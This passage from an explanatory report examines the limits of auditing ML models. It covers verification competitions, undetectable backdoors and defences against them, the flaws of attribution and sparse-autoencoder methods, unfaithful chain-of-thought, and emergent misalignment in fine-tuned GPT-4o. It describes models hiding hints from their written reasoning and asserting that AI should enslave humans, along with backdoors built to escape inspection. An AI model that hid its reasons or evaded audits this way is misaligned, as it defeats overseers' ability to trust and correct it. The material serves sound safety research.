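NP-hardness also describes only the worst case, and the hard networks might be rare exceptions that depend on precisely aligned weights. Soltanalian tested this idea mathematically by adding random noise with a standard deviation of 1/2,048 to every weight, in networks whose weights lay between −1 and 1. Even then, no exact verifier can be fast on average for every starting network, unless fast randomised methods can solve every problem in NP. Soltanalian does not claim that the networks people train are usually hard to verify. Measuring that requires running verifiers on them.

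### What verifiers could prove in 2026

An annual competition tests verifiers on questions about neural networks, each with a time limit. In 2026 it gave 13 verifiers 3,618 questions about 553 networks (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, 2026). The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bound propagation with branch-and-bound. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track and all 245 in a second track, or 94 per cent overall. A verifier can solve a question either by proving that the network has the property or by finding a counterexample that shows it does not. In the main track, the winner proved the property 1,982 times and found a counterexample 1,182 times.

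The winner's results on six of the sets of questions show how much the difficulty varies:

| Networks | Weights in each | Questions | Proved | Refuted | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Traffic-sign recognisers | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Photograph classifiers (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
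| Large photograph classifier (VGG16) | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |

VGG16 was the largest network in the competition. The winning verifier settled all 18 questions about it, though some allowed changes to only a single pixel. The vision transformers have less than a thousandth as many weights, yet the winner left more than a third of the questions about them unsettled. Transformers, the design behind today's large language models, multiply internal signals together and use curved functions as well as ReLUs, so straight-line bounds fit them less well. The competition's transformers were far smaller than any large language model and had only two or three layers, because the people who set the questions shrank them to make them easier to verify.

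These percentages depend heavily on how the questions were chosen. The proposers of the transformer set removed every question that a basic method could already answer, so 123 out of 200 understates how often a verifier would succeed on questions chosen at random. They also removed the cases in which a search had found a counterexample, so a faulty verifier that always answered "proved" would lose few points or none. One tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200. Those answers may be right, but this set could not have revealed any errors, and ACT gave 10 incorrect answers elsewhere.

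ACT was not alone in this. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer or failed to back up a claimed counterexample, including the winner, which did so once. Agate had the most such results, 955, which its developer attributes partly to a last-minute bug. Verifiers are programs too, and a bug in one can make its proofs wrong. The organisers hope eventually to require each tool to write out its proofs so that a second, simpler program can check them. Rounding can also cause errors. Many verifiers reason about exact numbers, but the computers that run the networks round them, so a property that barely holds in the proof can fail when the network runs.

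Ladner and colleagues also included a deliberately basic tool, SuperSimple, which searches for counterexamples and then tries linear bounds without any splitting. It proved 544 properties in the main track, against the winner's 1,982. Some of the difference is due to SuperSimple running without a graphics processor, but splitting clearly makes many proofs possible. The tools are also becoming easier to build. Two researchers created Vibecheck in two months with Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code. It came second, with 3,108 questions solved in the main track and no wrong answers.

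### What a proof about small changes leaves open

Most of the competition's questions about images are whether a network that classifies a photograph correctly will still give the same answer when every pixel value may change by a small amount, such as 1/255, a single step on the usual brightness scale. If each value in a small colour photograph with 3,072 values can stay the same or move one step up or down, there are about 10¹⁴⁶⁵ possible images. Testing them all individually is impossible, but a verifier may be able to cover them all in under two minutes.

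But all those images look the same to a person, and the proof covers nothing outside the set. A photograph of the same object from another angle differs from the original by far more than one step in most pixels, so it needs its own proof. A verifier cannot prove anything in advance about photographs nobody has taken.

A model can also be stable and wrong. Suppose that a model recognises pneumonia by a stamp that one hospital prints in the corner of its scans. Changing each pixel by one step leaves the stamp legible, so the model's answer stays the same and the verifier correctly certifies the model as stable, even though it has learned a shortcut. The certificate does not show which part of the scan the model relies on, and explanation methods that try to show this have mathematical limits too. A proof about one-step changes also does not cover a backdoor whose trigger is a white square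 on a dark background, because the square changes some pixels by up to 255 steps.

Allowing larger changes makes the proofs harder and lowers the models' accuracy. Ladner and colleagues give figures for image classifiers trained to be easy to verify. One of them classified 83.5 per cent of test photographs correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove for 66.0 per cent that the answer would stay correct under any change of up to 2/255. For a classifier trained to withstand changes of up to 8/255, the figures were 57.2 and 35.5 per cent.

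Proofs are more useful when the inputs are a few physical quantities, because an engineer can then state what the system must do over the whole range of conditions. The ACAS Xu networks take five numbers that describe the positions and movements of two aircraft, and the properties to be proved cover ranges of these numbers. Another set of 12 questions is about whether controllers with two to six state variables meet a safety condition everywhere within stated limits. The winner settled all 12, proving six and refuting six. A proof of this kind rules out a hidden trigger that would break the property anywhere in the range.

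Language offers no such range of conditions. One of the competition's sentence classifiers is meant to recognise when a user asks whether a chatbot is human, a question the chatbot ought to answer honestly. A separate, larger language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, which the classifier's makers reduce to 30. They reword the sentence in several ways that keep its meaning and draw a box around the resulting points in 30-dimensional space. The verifier then checks whether the classifier gives the same answer throughout the box. The proof does not cover the larger model, and a rewording that nobody thought of may fall outside the box. The box also contains points that match no real sentence, so some of the 662 counterexamples may be harmless.

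No verifier could check a broader property, such as "never gives dangerous medical advice", without a precise definition of dangerous advice, which nobody has. Faster computers and better bounds would not remove this limit, because it comes from the specification.

### Backdoors that inspection cannot find

A buyer may hope that reading the weights will expose tampering that tests miss. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) imagine a tax authority that buys a model to screen returns for fraud. The model is right 90 per cent of the time, but the company that built it has rigged it so that a tiny change to a return, such as a particular abbreviation in the street address, makes the model accept it. The company can then sell the right abbreviation to tax evaders. The authority can inspect every weight in the model.

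In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) proved that a backdoor in one large class of deep networks can escape detection even with white-box access. The backdoor lets whoever trained the model take any input and produce a different one that the model treats as almost identical.

The theorem has two parts, and only the second needs cryptography. The first is that the weights of a tampered model follow almost the same probability distribution as those of an untampered one, so even an inspector with unlimited computing power could do little better than guess. This is a statistical result that depends on no unproved assumption. The second is that nobody except the backdoor's owner can find the same pairs of inputs in a reasonable time. If anyone could find them by searching, the backdoor would be of little use to its owner. To prove this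 second part, Bogdanov and colleagues assume that certain problems about lattices are too hard for any fast algorithm. A lattice is a regular grid of points, here in a very large number of dimensions. Much of the encryption designed to withstand quantum computers relies on closely related assumptions.

In late November 2026, rumours spread that an AI model had broken widely used encryption. On 30 November, Anthropic published four papers on lattices, and the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a new panel of cryptographers, issued a statement on them. One paper describes a quantum attack on structured lattices, whose extra algebraic regularity makes encryption more efficient. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), Anthropic found no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices, and no better attack by ordinary computers on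 any mainstream lattice system. The panel also said that other results in the papers strengthen the case for unstructured lattices.

The backdoor theorem relies on unstructured lattices, so its assumption survives. Even for structured lattices the danger is remote. Martin (2026) reports in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that an attack on the weakest versions of the current standards would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations. CIRG also mentions attacks that use the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis and run on ordinary computers, but these too apply to structured lattices. If somebody did break unstructured lattices, inspectors would be no better at telling tampered models from untampered ones. Outsiders might, however, be able to find the inputs that trigger the backdoor, and its owner would then lose the advantage.

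The theorem covers only networks that meet particular design restrictions, which today's large language models do not. Bogdanov and colleagues describe an earlier result that extends to some language models, but it requires even the models without backdoors to contain deliberately scrambled circuits, and they consider it far from practical. Auditors of language models may therefore still find many backdoors. The theorem rules out a universal test that could examine the weights of any network and certify that it has no backdoor. It also applies only to inspecting the finished model, so a buyer who supervises the training may have evidence that the weights cannot provide.

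### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Goldwasser and colleagues propose a defence that does not depend on detection. They compare it to handwashing, which removes invisible germs and does no harm if there are none. The idea comes from work in the 1980s on programs that correct their own errors.

Suppose that a model should compute *f*(*x*) = 3*x* mod 7, the remainder when 3*x* is divided by 7, for whole numbers from 0 to 6. The correct outputs for 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 are 0, 3, 6, 2, 5, 1 and 4. An attacker has corrupted the model at *x* = 5 only, so that it returns 4 there instead of 1. A user who needs *f*(5) does not know this and does not ask for it directly. The user picks a random number *r*, asks the model for *f*(5 + *r*) and *f*(*r*), and subtracts the second answer from the first. The result should be right because

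3(5 + *r*) − 3*r* = 3 × 5,

whatever *r* is. If *r* = 2, then 5 + 2 = 7, which counts as 0 because only remainders matter. The model gives *f*(0) = 0 and *f*(2) = 6, and 0 − 6 = −6, which has the same remainder as 1. The user has the correct value without ever sending the corrupted input.

If *r* is 0 or 5, one of the two questions is *f*(5) itself, and the user gets a wrong answer, 4 or 5. The other five choices of *r* all give the correct answer, 1. Repeating the procedure with fresh random numbers and taking the most common answer makes an error steadily less likely. In a realistic task, the corrupted inputs would be a much smaller share of the total. If the model is wrong on 1 per cent of inputs, each question has a 1 per cent chance of hitting one of them, so a single round fails at most 2 per cent of the time.

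The defence works because the attacker can choose the input that matters but not *r*. Each question on its own is a completely random input, so the attacker could reliably spoil the answer only by corrupting a large share of all inputs, which ordinary testing would soon reveal. Random tests alone are useless against a well-hidden trigger, but this procedure makes them useful again. By the rule of three, 3,000 clean tests put the error rate below about 0.1 per cent, and the procedure then has an error rate of at most about 0.2 per cent per round on any input, including one the attacker chose.

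Randomised smoothing, a more familiar defence, also queries the model several times and combines the answers, but it uses slightly altered copies of the original input. Goldwasser and colleagues explain why this fails against a backdoor. An attacker targeting one input can also corrupt the model's answers for everything close to it, with no noticeable loss of overall accuracy. It would then be possible to prove that the answer is stable under small changes, even though the answer is wrong. The new defence queries the model on inputs far from the one under attack.

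It needs only black-box access and makes no assumption about the model beyond what the user can test. It does make a strong assumption about the task. There has to be a known rule that links the right answer for one input to the right answers for random others, as subtraction does in the example. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that their methods work in three settings:

- The correct answers are close to a linear function of the inputs, such as a weighted sum.
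- They are close to a polynomial, which may also include squares and products of the inputs.
- They are yes-or-no answers close to a "Fourier-heavy" function, one that a few simple patterns largely determine. Examples include rules that depend on only a few of the inputs, and short decision trees.

The method corrects one answer at a time in the first two settings and produces an entire clean model in the third. Real data need not fit the function perfectly, but some assumption about the task is necessary, because Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that no such defence can work for every possible source of data.

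Few of the tasks for which people buy opaque models are known to have this structure. The correct diagnosis for one scan can't be calculated by subtracting the diagnoses for two random scans, and nobody has found a rule of that kind for essays or conversations. Where the structure is known, an interpretable model may be enough. A tax authority that knew fraud was close to a weighted sum of the entries on a return could often fit that sum itself, without the outside company. Goldwasser and colleagues accept that their defence is worthwhile only when it takes fewer resources than learning the task from scratch, and they describe their results as preliminary evidence that such methods could one day protect models in real use.

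## Tests of explanation methods against known answers

Nobody knows the correct explanation for an opaque model's output, so a false explanation can be mistaken for a true one. Researchers therefore test explanation methods on cases where they already know the answer, such as a function simple enough to read or a network with random weights, which has learned nothing to explain. Several widely used methods have done badly on these tests.

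### Dividing the credit among the inputs

Feature attribution, one of the most common kinds of explanation, gives each input a number for how much it contributed to the output. A lender might use it to see how far an applicant's income or age lowered a credit score. Many attribution methods use a rule that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a team's winnings among its players. The rule supposes that players join the team one at a time, and gives each player the average amount they add to the total on joining, taken over every possible order. This average is called the player's Shapley value.

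In a model, the inputs take the place of the players. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, give the formula for input *i* out of *n*:

*φᵢ* = Σ [*g*(*T* ∪ {*i*}) − *g*(*T*)] / [*n* × C(*n* − 1, |*T*|)].

The sum runs over every set *T* of inputs that leaves out *i*. Here |*T*| is the number of inputs in the set, and C(*n* − 1, |*T*|) is the number of such sets of that size. The term *g*(*T*) is the model's expected output when only the inputs in *T* are known, minus its average output. With two inputs there are only two orders, and the formula becomes

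*φ*₁ = ½[*g*({1}) − *g*(∅)] + ½[*g*({1, 2}) − *g*({2})].

A model can't run with an input missing, so the missing value has to be filled in. The conditional version averages the output over the cases in the data that share the known inputs. The interventional version holds the known inputs fixed and draws the missing ones from the whole data set, ignoring any connection between the known and missing inputs.

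Janzing and colleagues show the difference with the function *f*(*x*₁, *x*₂) = *x*₁, which ignores its second input. In the data, *x*₂ always equals *x*₁, and each is 0 or 1 equally often. For the input (1, 1), the expected outputs are:

| Known inputs | Conditional | Interventional |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| *x*₁ = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| *x*₂ = 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The two versions differ only when *x*₂ alone is known. Under the conditional version, *x*₂ = 1 implies that *x*₁ is also 1, so the expected output is 1. Under the interventional version, *x*₁ is still equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the expected output is 0.5. The conditional credit for *x*₂ is therefore ½(1 − 0.5) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.25, and *x*₁ also gets 0.25. The interventional credit for *x*₂ is ½(0.5 − 0.5) + ½(1 − 1) = 0, and *x*₁ gets ½(1 − 0.5) + ½(1 − 0.5) = 0.5. Both pairs add up to 0.5, the difference between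 the model's output and its average output.

This matters to anyone checking whether a model uses a protected attribute such as ethnicity. Suppose that *x*₁ records whether an applicant lives in a certain district and *x*₂ whether the applicant belongs to a minority, and that in the data the district's residents are exactly the members of the minority. The conditional version gives ethnicity half the credit, although the model uses only the district. It would give the same credits to a model that used only ethnicity, so its scores do not distinguish the two. The interventional version gives ethnicity 0 for the first model and 0.5 for the second. But both models make the same decision about every applicant in the data, dividing applicants exactly along ethnic lines. An auditor therefore has to compare the two groups' outcomes to find out whether the minority fares as well as everyone else,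 because an interventional score of zero is no evidence that it does.

Janzing and colleagues prefer the interventional version because it reflects how the output would change if somebody changed an input. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) reports that other researchers want to measure indirect influence, and count it as a strength that the conditional version can credit an input the model doesn't read. The conditional version requires a further model of how the inputs are related, but the interventional version runs the original model on combinations of inputs that may never occur, such as (1, 0) in the example. The designers of SHAP, a popular software package for calculating Shapley values, justified it with the conditional version but approximated that version with the interventional one, so a user could easily misread what the resulting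 chart measures.

The comparison group also affects the credits. Suppose a model adds two independent inputs, each either 1 or 2, and an applicant has a 2 on both. If 10 per cent of the comparison group have a 2 on the first input and 90 per cent have a 2 on the second, the credits are 0.9 and 0.1, even though the model treats the inputs identically. Janzing and colleagues consider this reasonable, because the credits account for the difference between the output and the average, and the rarer value contributes more of that difference. But an applicant would be wrong to conclude that the first input is nine times as important to the model.

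*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of these methods, reports an earlier comparison of six methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean identical rankings of the inputs. Sarpong and Commey want researchers to state the assumptions behind every attribution. They also warn that whoever supplies a model can manipulate its explanations.

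### What the impossibility theorem rules out

Shapley credits add up to the model's output minus its average output, a property called completeness. They are also linear, so if one model's output is the sum of two others' outputs, its credits are the sums of theirs. Integrated Gradients also has both properties. It follows a straight line from a reference input to the actual one and adds up the model's slope with respect to each input along the way.

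*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau and colleagues, 2022; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2024) proves that a complete and linear method can do no better than random guessing when someone uses its credits to infer how a model behaves. The theorem assumes a "moderately rich" class of possible models, a condition that neural networks easily meet.

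Two small models with a single input show how this can happen. The input takes the values 1 to 5 equally often.

| Input | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output of model A | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Output of model B | 0 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Models A and B both have an average output of 1, and both output 2 when the input is 3. Completeness requires the credits to add up to the output minus the average, which is 2 − 1 = 1. There is only one input, so its credit is 1 in both models. Raising the input to 4 would increase A's output to 3 and cut B's to 0. An applicant who asks whether a higher value would help therefore gets the same number from both models, although it would help with A but hurt with B. With several inputs, the proof also needs linearity, which lets it treat a model as a sum of simpler ones.

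The theorem is about the worst case, so it does not show that the credits mislead for every network, or for the one a particular bank uses. It covers only attribution methods that are complete and linear, so Sarpong and Commey's description of it as proving that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements is too broad.

An auditor still has three ways to get a reliable answer. First, if the auditor knows that the model is a weighted sum of its inputs, the credits reveal its behaviour, because raising an input has the same effect everywhere. Second, the auditor can use the gradient, the model's slope at the actual input, which is not complete in this sense and correctly predicts the effect of a small enough change. Third, the auditor can run the model again with a different input. Bilodeau and colleagues found that once a user has defined the question precisely,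 repeated runs can do better than many complex attribution methods.

In the lending example, the auditor can change an applicant's recorded ethnicity and leave the district alone. The first model's output stays at 1, and the second model's falls to 0. This test takes one extra query and needs only black-box access. It shows whether the model's output depends on recorded ethnicity for that applicant, but a claim about all applicants needs many more queries and is subject to the usual limits on testing.

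*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that even for very simple functions with a single group of correlated inputs, no way of giving each input its own number can represent what the function does. It also shows that giving credit to groups of inputs can work. A lender could, for example, report one figure for district and ethnicity together, although that figure would not show which of them the model uses.

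### Heat maps that ignore the model

For images, attribution methods usually produce a saliency map, which is meant to highlight the pixels that mattered most. A map that highlights the bird in a photograph of a bird looks convincing, but *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) pointed out that an edge detector produces similar pictures without using the model or its training data.

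"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" proposed two checks. The first replaces a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, to see whether the saliency map changes. The second shuffles the labels on the training images, trains a new network until it has memorised more than 95 per cent of the shuffled labels, and compares its maps with those of a properly trained network. For example, if a map stayed the same when the network was trained on CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses, it could not be explaining how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

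Plain gradients passed both checks, as did GradCAM, which works from the network's last image-processing layer. Guided Backpropagation failed, and so did Guided GradCAM, which combines it with GradCAM. Their maps barely changed even when all the weights were random. Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. The outline of the bird remained visible after several layers had lost their trained weights, so anyone judging by eye would have missed that the signs of the values had become scrambled. Pixels that had counted for an answer could now count against it.

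The checks became a standard reference, but *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that their results depend on the task. If an image contains one object on an empty background, a map has little else to highlight, whatever the network has learned. The paper therefore used images with several objects, only one of which determined the label, so it was known which object a good map should highlight. Guided Backpropagation passed this version, so a failure under the original checks may reflect the images as much as the method. Passing the checks is also weak evidence that a map is correct, since a map can change whenever the weights change and still be wrong.

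### The dead salmon test

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found spots in the salmon's brain whose activity appeared to track the emotions in the photographs. The analysis compared so many spots that some matched by chance, and it did not correct for this. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability research has a similar problem, because many of its methods find explanations even in networks with random weights, which have learned nothing.

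The proposed remedy is a statistical test. A researcher applies the same method to the trained network and to *B* copies with random weights, and scores how well each explanation fits. If *k* of the random copies score at least as well as the trained network, the p-value is

*p* = (1 + *k*)/(*B* + 1).

If 3 of 100 random copies match or beat the trained network, *p* is 4/101, or about 0.04. With as few as 20 copies, *p* can still fall just below the conventional threshold of 0.05, since its smallest possible value is 1/21, or about 0.048.

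*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies this test to probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a property from a network's internal signals. One set of probes classified film reviews as positive or negative using the signals inside BERT, an early language model from Google. The probes did much better than guessing at every layer, which researchers might once have reported as evidence that BERT represents sentiment. But at every layer, their results were statistically indistinguishable from those on 100 randomised copies. Random layers mix up the signals from the words without erasing them, so a probe can still detect traces of a word such as "awful".

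Some findings remained. In tests for parts of speech, BERT's middle layers still beat the random copies, though by much less than they beat a simple baseline. Other probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names in Pythia-160M, a small open language model. These probes explained about 45 per cent of the variation before the names had passed through any of the model's processing layers. Random layers reduced this to 38 per cent. Trained layers did slightly better than random ones, and by the last layers the difference was far too large to be chance. The model had learned something about geography, but much of the information the probes found was present before the first layer.

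The paper calls this test a low bar, because an explanation can beat random networks and still be one of several that fit equally well. In its example, a network has one input, *X*, which is 0 or 1. Two internal parts, A and B, each copy *X*, and the output is 1 if either part is 1. A common way to find the parts responsible for a behaviour is to switch off all the others and see whether the behaviour continues. Here, the output still equals *X* when either part is switched off, so the method suggests that A is responsible if B is switched off, and that B is responsible if A is switched off.

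A different experiment resolves this. If the researcher forces A to 1 while *X* is 0, the output becomes 1. If only B mattered, the output would be 0. Forcing B to 1 similarly rules out the view that only A matters, so the only explanation left is that both matter. In a large network, nobody knows in advance which experiments will separate the rival explanations, and the paper recommends reporting every explanation that still fits.

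### How a sparse autoencoder works

Sparse autoencoders are the best-known attempt to recover the directions that a network uses to store concepts in superposition. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard design.

1. Researchers run the model on a large amount of text and record its internal signals at one layer. Each record **x** is a list of numbers.
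2. An encoder converts **x** into a much longer list **z**, using the formula **z** = ReLU(*W***x** + **b**), where *W* and **b** are adjustable. In Korznikov and colleagues' experiments, **z** has 32 times as many entries as **x**.
3. A decoder assigns a direction **d**ⱼ to each entry and tries to rebuild the original signals as *z*₁**d**₁ + *z*₂**d**₂ + …, plus a constant.
4. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to reduce the squared error of the rebuilt signals plus *λ* × (*z*₁ + *z*₂ + …). The second part is a penalty that pushes most entries to 0. Some designs set a limit on the number of active entries instead.
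5. A person or another language model reads the passages that activate an entry most strongly and writes a description, such as "legal terms".

The earlier example of three concepts in two dimensions shows why the penalty matters. The concepts had the directions (1, 0), (−½, √3/2) and (−½, −√3/2). A sparse autoencoder that has learned these three directions can rebuild the second concept with a single entry of 1, so the penalty is *λ* × 1. Another that has learned the directions right, left, up and down can rebuild it as 0.5 times left plus 0.87 times up, with a penalty of *λ* × 1.37. Both have zero error, but none of the second autoencoder's directions stands for the second concept. Only the penalty favours the correct set, and training may still not find it.

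### Sparse autoencoders against known features

In February 2026, Korznikov and colleagues tested whether training finds the right directions. They chose 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and made each artificial signal by adding together about 20 of them in varying amounts. They then trained four leading sparse autoencoder designs, giving each the correct number of directions and of active entries.

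In the more realistic version, some features occurred thousands of times more often than others. All four designs explained about 71 per cent of the variance in the signals, which researchers would normally consider reasonably good. But three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features. The fourth, TopK, which allows a fixed number of active entries per record, recovered 43 per cent.

Almost all the features that all four designs found were among the most frequent. This is worrying for anyone looking for hidden behaviour, because a feature that responds only to a secret trigger would be extremely rare in ordinary text.

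Differences in frequency do not fully explain why features were missed. When all the features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 per cent of them, but the other three designs recovered almost none (one found 3 out of 3,200), despite explaining about 67 per cent of the variance. Korznikov and colleagues expect real features to be harder to recover because, unlike the artificial ones, they tend to occur together.

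Nobody has a list of the true features of a real language model, so for their second experiment Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary sparse autoencoders with handicapped ones. They used signals from Gemma-2-2B, an open model from Google, and tried three handicaps. One fixed the decoder's directions at random values, and another did the same to the encoder. The third, called soft-frozen, let each decoder direction move during training but required it to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. The scores that Korznikov and colleagues highlight are close:

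| Measure | Fully trained | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability: how well another model predicts, from an entry's description, which passages activate it | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Probing: how well a single entry identifies a concept such as sentiment | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing: how cleanly changing entries alters one fact and leaves others alone | 0.72 | 0.73 |

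The comparison is less damaging than it looks, because the closest matches generally come from the soft-frozen baseline, which is only partly random. A direction of length 1 with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can have a component of 0.6 at right angles to it, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, and training can set that component freely. Results were worse when the decoder directions or the encoder were fully random, which shows that learning helps. With fully random decoder directions, the variance explained fell to 0.58 and the editing score to between 0.57 and 0.62. With a fully random encoder, only about 30 per cent of entries scored above 0.7 for interpretability, on a measure where guessing would score 0.5.

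The results undermine the common inference that a sparse autoencoder with readable entries and high scores has learned meaningful directions. It can have both even when its directions have stayed close to their random starting points. In one probing setting, even fully random decoder directions scored 0.70, the same as trained ones. Korznikov and colleagues point out that among tens of thousands of entries, some will match almost any concept by chance. They present their findings as a criticism of how researchers evaluate sparse autoencoders, not as a verdict against the method.

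### Replies and repairs

An earlier experiment had caused a similar argument. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* randomised the language model and trained a sparse autoencoder on it. In many settings, the autoencoder's entries scored about as well for interpretability as those from a trained model. According to one participant in an online discussion, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, Adam Karvonen, Sam Marks and other interpretability researchers accepted the results but attributed them partly to the automatic system that writes and scores the descriptions. The participant also found it unsurprising that sparse autoencoders pick up features of the data rather than the model.

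There is good support for blaming the measurements. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin audited SAEBench, the standard set of tests, and concluded that researchers should stop using two of its measures. The others were noisier, and worse at separating good sparse autoencoders from bad ones, than the field had assumed. When tests separate good from bad poorly, a near-tie between a trained system and a handicapped one is less surprising. But much of the evidence in favour of sparse autoencoders comes from the same tests, so this defence weakens that evidence too.

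Two sparse autoencoders that start from different random weights often learn different features from the same signals, so an auditor cannot be sure that a feature belongs to the model. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) changes the training to make separate runs agree more closely, partly by controlling how the learned directions relate to one another. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) suggests that the disagreement may matter less than it seems, because the spaces that the directions span are more stable across runs than the individual directions. An auditor could then rely on the group of directions, though not on the label attached to any one of them.

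A sparse autoencoder can learn the right direction for a feature and still not respond when the feature is present. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, counted an artificial feature as recovered if a learned direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.90 with it. For 9 per cent of the recovered features in a well-trained autoencoder, the matching entry never became active when the feature was present. In a degraded autoencoder, the figure was 77 per cent. Korznikov and colleagues also measured recovery by direction, so some of the features they counted as found may have had the same problem.

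All these repairs face the difficulty that true features are known only in artificial data. The October 2026 survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* warns that recovering features better in artificial data does not necessarily mean explaining a real language model better. One way round this is to create a known cause in ordinary text. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, 2026) uses pairs of sentences that differ by a single edit, which either adds a clause with a clear sentiment to a neutral sentence or deletes the one word that carried the sentiment. It then tests whether attribution methods can pick out the sparse-autoencoder features whose activity changed.

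A changed feature ranked above an unchanged one 79 per cent of the time after an addition, but only 52 per cent of the time after a deletion, close to the 50 per cent expected by chance. This could be a serious weakness for a rejected applicant, whose application may have failed because something was missing. Xie and Al-Moubayed also found that attribution methods often agreed with one another but poorly matched the measured effects of changing the features, so agreement between two methods is weak evidence that either is right. The experiment used GPT-2 Small, which has only 124 million weights, and the exact rates may not carry over to larger models.

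### Whether written reasoning reveals the cause of an answer

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and readers can easily assume that it shows how the model reached the answer. Researchers can test this assumption with only black-box access by adding a known cause to the prompt. They ask a multiple-choice question, then repeat it with a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours option C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the change, and faithful reasoning would mention the hint.

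Anthropic's researchers ran this test with six kinds of hint in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39 per cent of the time. In most cases, a reader of the reasoning would have found an argument for the answer but no sign that the hint had prompted it.

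Arcuschin and colleagues, in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), tested models without giving them a hint. They asked pairs of questions, such as whether one river is longer than another and whether the second is longer than the first. A model that argues for yes both times must have made at least one argument fit an answer it was already inclined to give. By this measure, the rate of unfaithful reasoning was 13 per cent for GPT-4o mini and 0.04 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length.

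The same Claude model looks unreliable on one test and almost perfect on the other because the tests detect different failures. Paired questions reveal a hidden influence only if it makes the model contradict itself, so they would miss a hint that pushes every answer in a consistent direction. The low rate is good evidence that the model is consistent, but weak evidence that its reasoning mentions everything that influenced its answers. Newer models have since replaced all of those tested, and may have different rates.

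*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* concludes from this research that written reasoning is typically unfaithful, because many plausible stories can justify the same answer after the fact. The hint experiments support this for questions that a model can answer without working through the steps. On a long calculation, the model may need to write down intermediate results to reach the answer, so the written steps are more likely to be part of the cause. A reader can test this by altering a step and checking whether the answer changes.

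## Experiments with models whose flaws are known

An audit, like an explanation method, is hard to evaluate unless somebody already knows the right answer. Researchers therefore train a flaw into a model and see whether people or programs that don't know what it is can find it. Similar experiments show how flaws get into models without anyone noticing. Most of them use fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller, specialised set of examples. Companies routinely fine-tune models for particular tasks. Two lines of research that began in 2025 found that fine-tuning can change behaviour that seems unrelated to the examples.

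### Narrow training with broad effects

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks. In each task, a user asked for help with a program, and the answer consisted only of code with a security hole. The fine-tuned model then wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time. It also gave harmful answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. In some it asserted that AI should enslave humans, and in others it praised Nazi ideology or offered illegal advice. Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment. A misaligned model is one whose behaviour conflicts with what its developers intended.

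Betley and colleagues measured the effect with eight open questions, such as what the model would do if it ruled the world. A second language model scored each answer for harm, and they discarded incoherent answers. The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20 per cent of the time, and the original never did. The rate was about 50 per cent for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models. Because the questions were few and selected, these figures do not show how often an ordinary user would get a harmful answer.

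Three comparison models help narrow down the cause of the misalignment. One was trained on secure code, and another on the same insecure code but in examples where the user asked for it, for instance to teach a class about security. Neither became broadly misaligned. Since the insecure code was identical, Betley and colleagues suggest that the misalignment depends on the intent the answers seem to reveal. The third model, trained to comply with harmful requests, did so but showed no comparable misalignment elsewhere. The insecure-code model typically still refused openly harmful requests, so a developer who tested only for refusals could have judged it safe.

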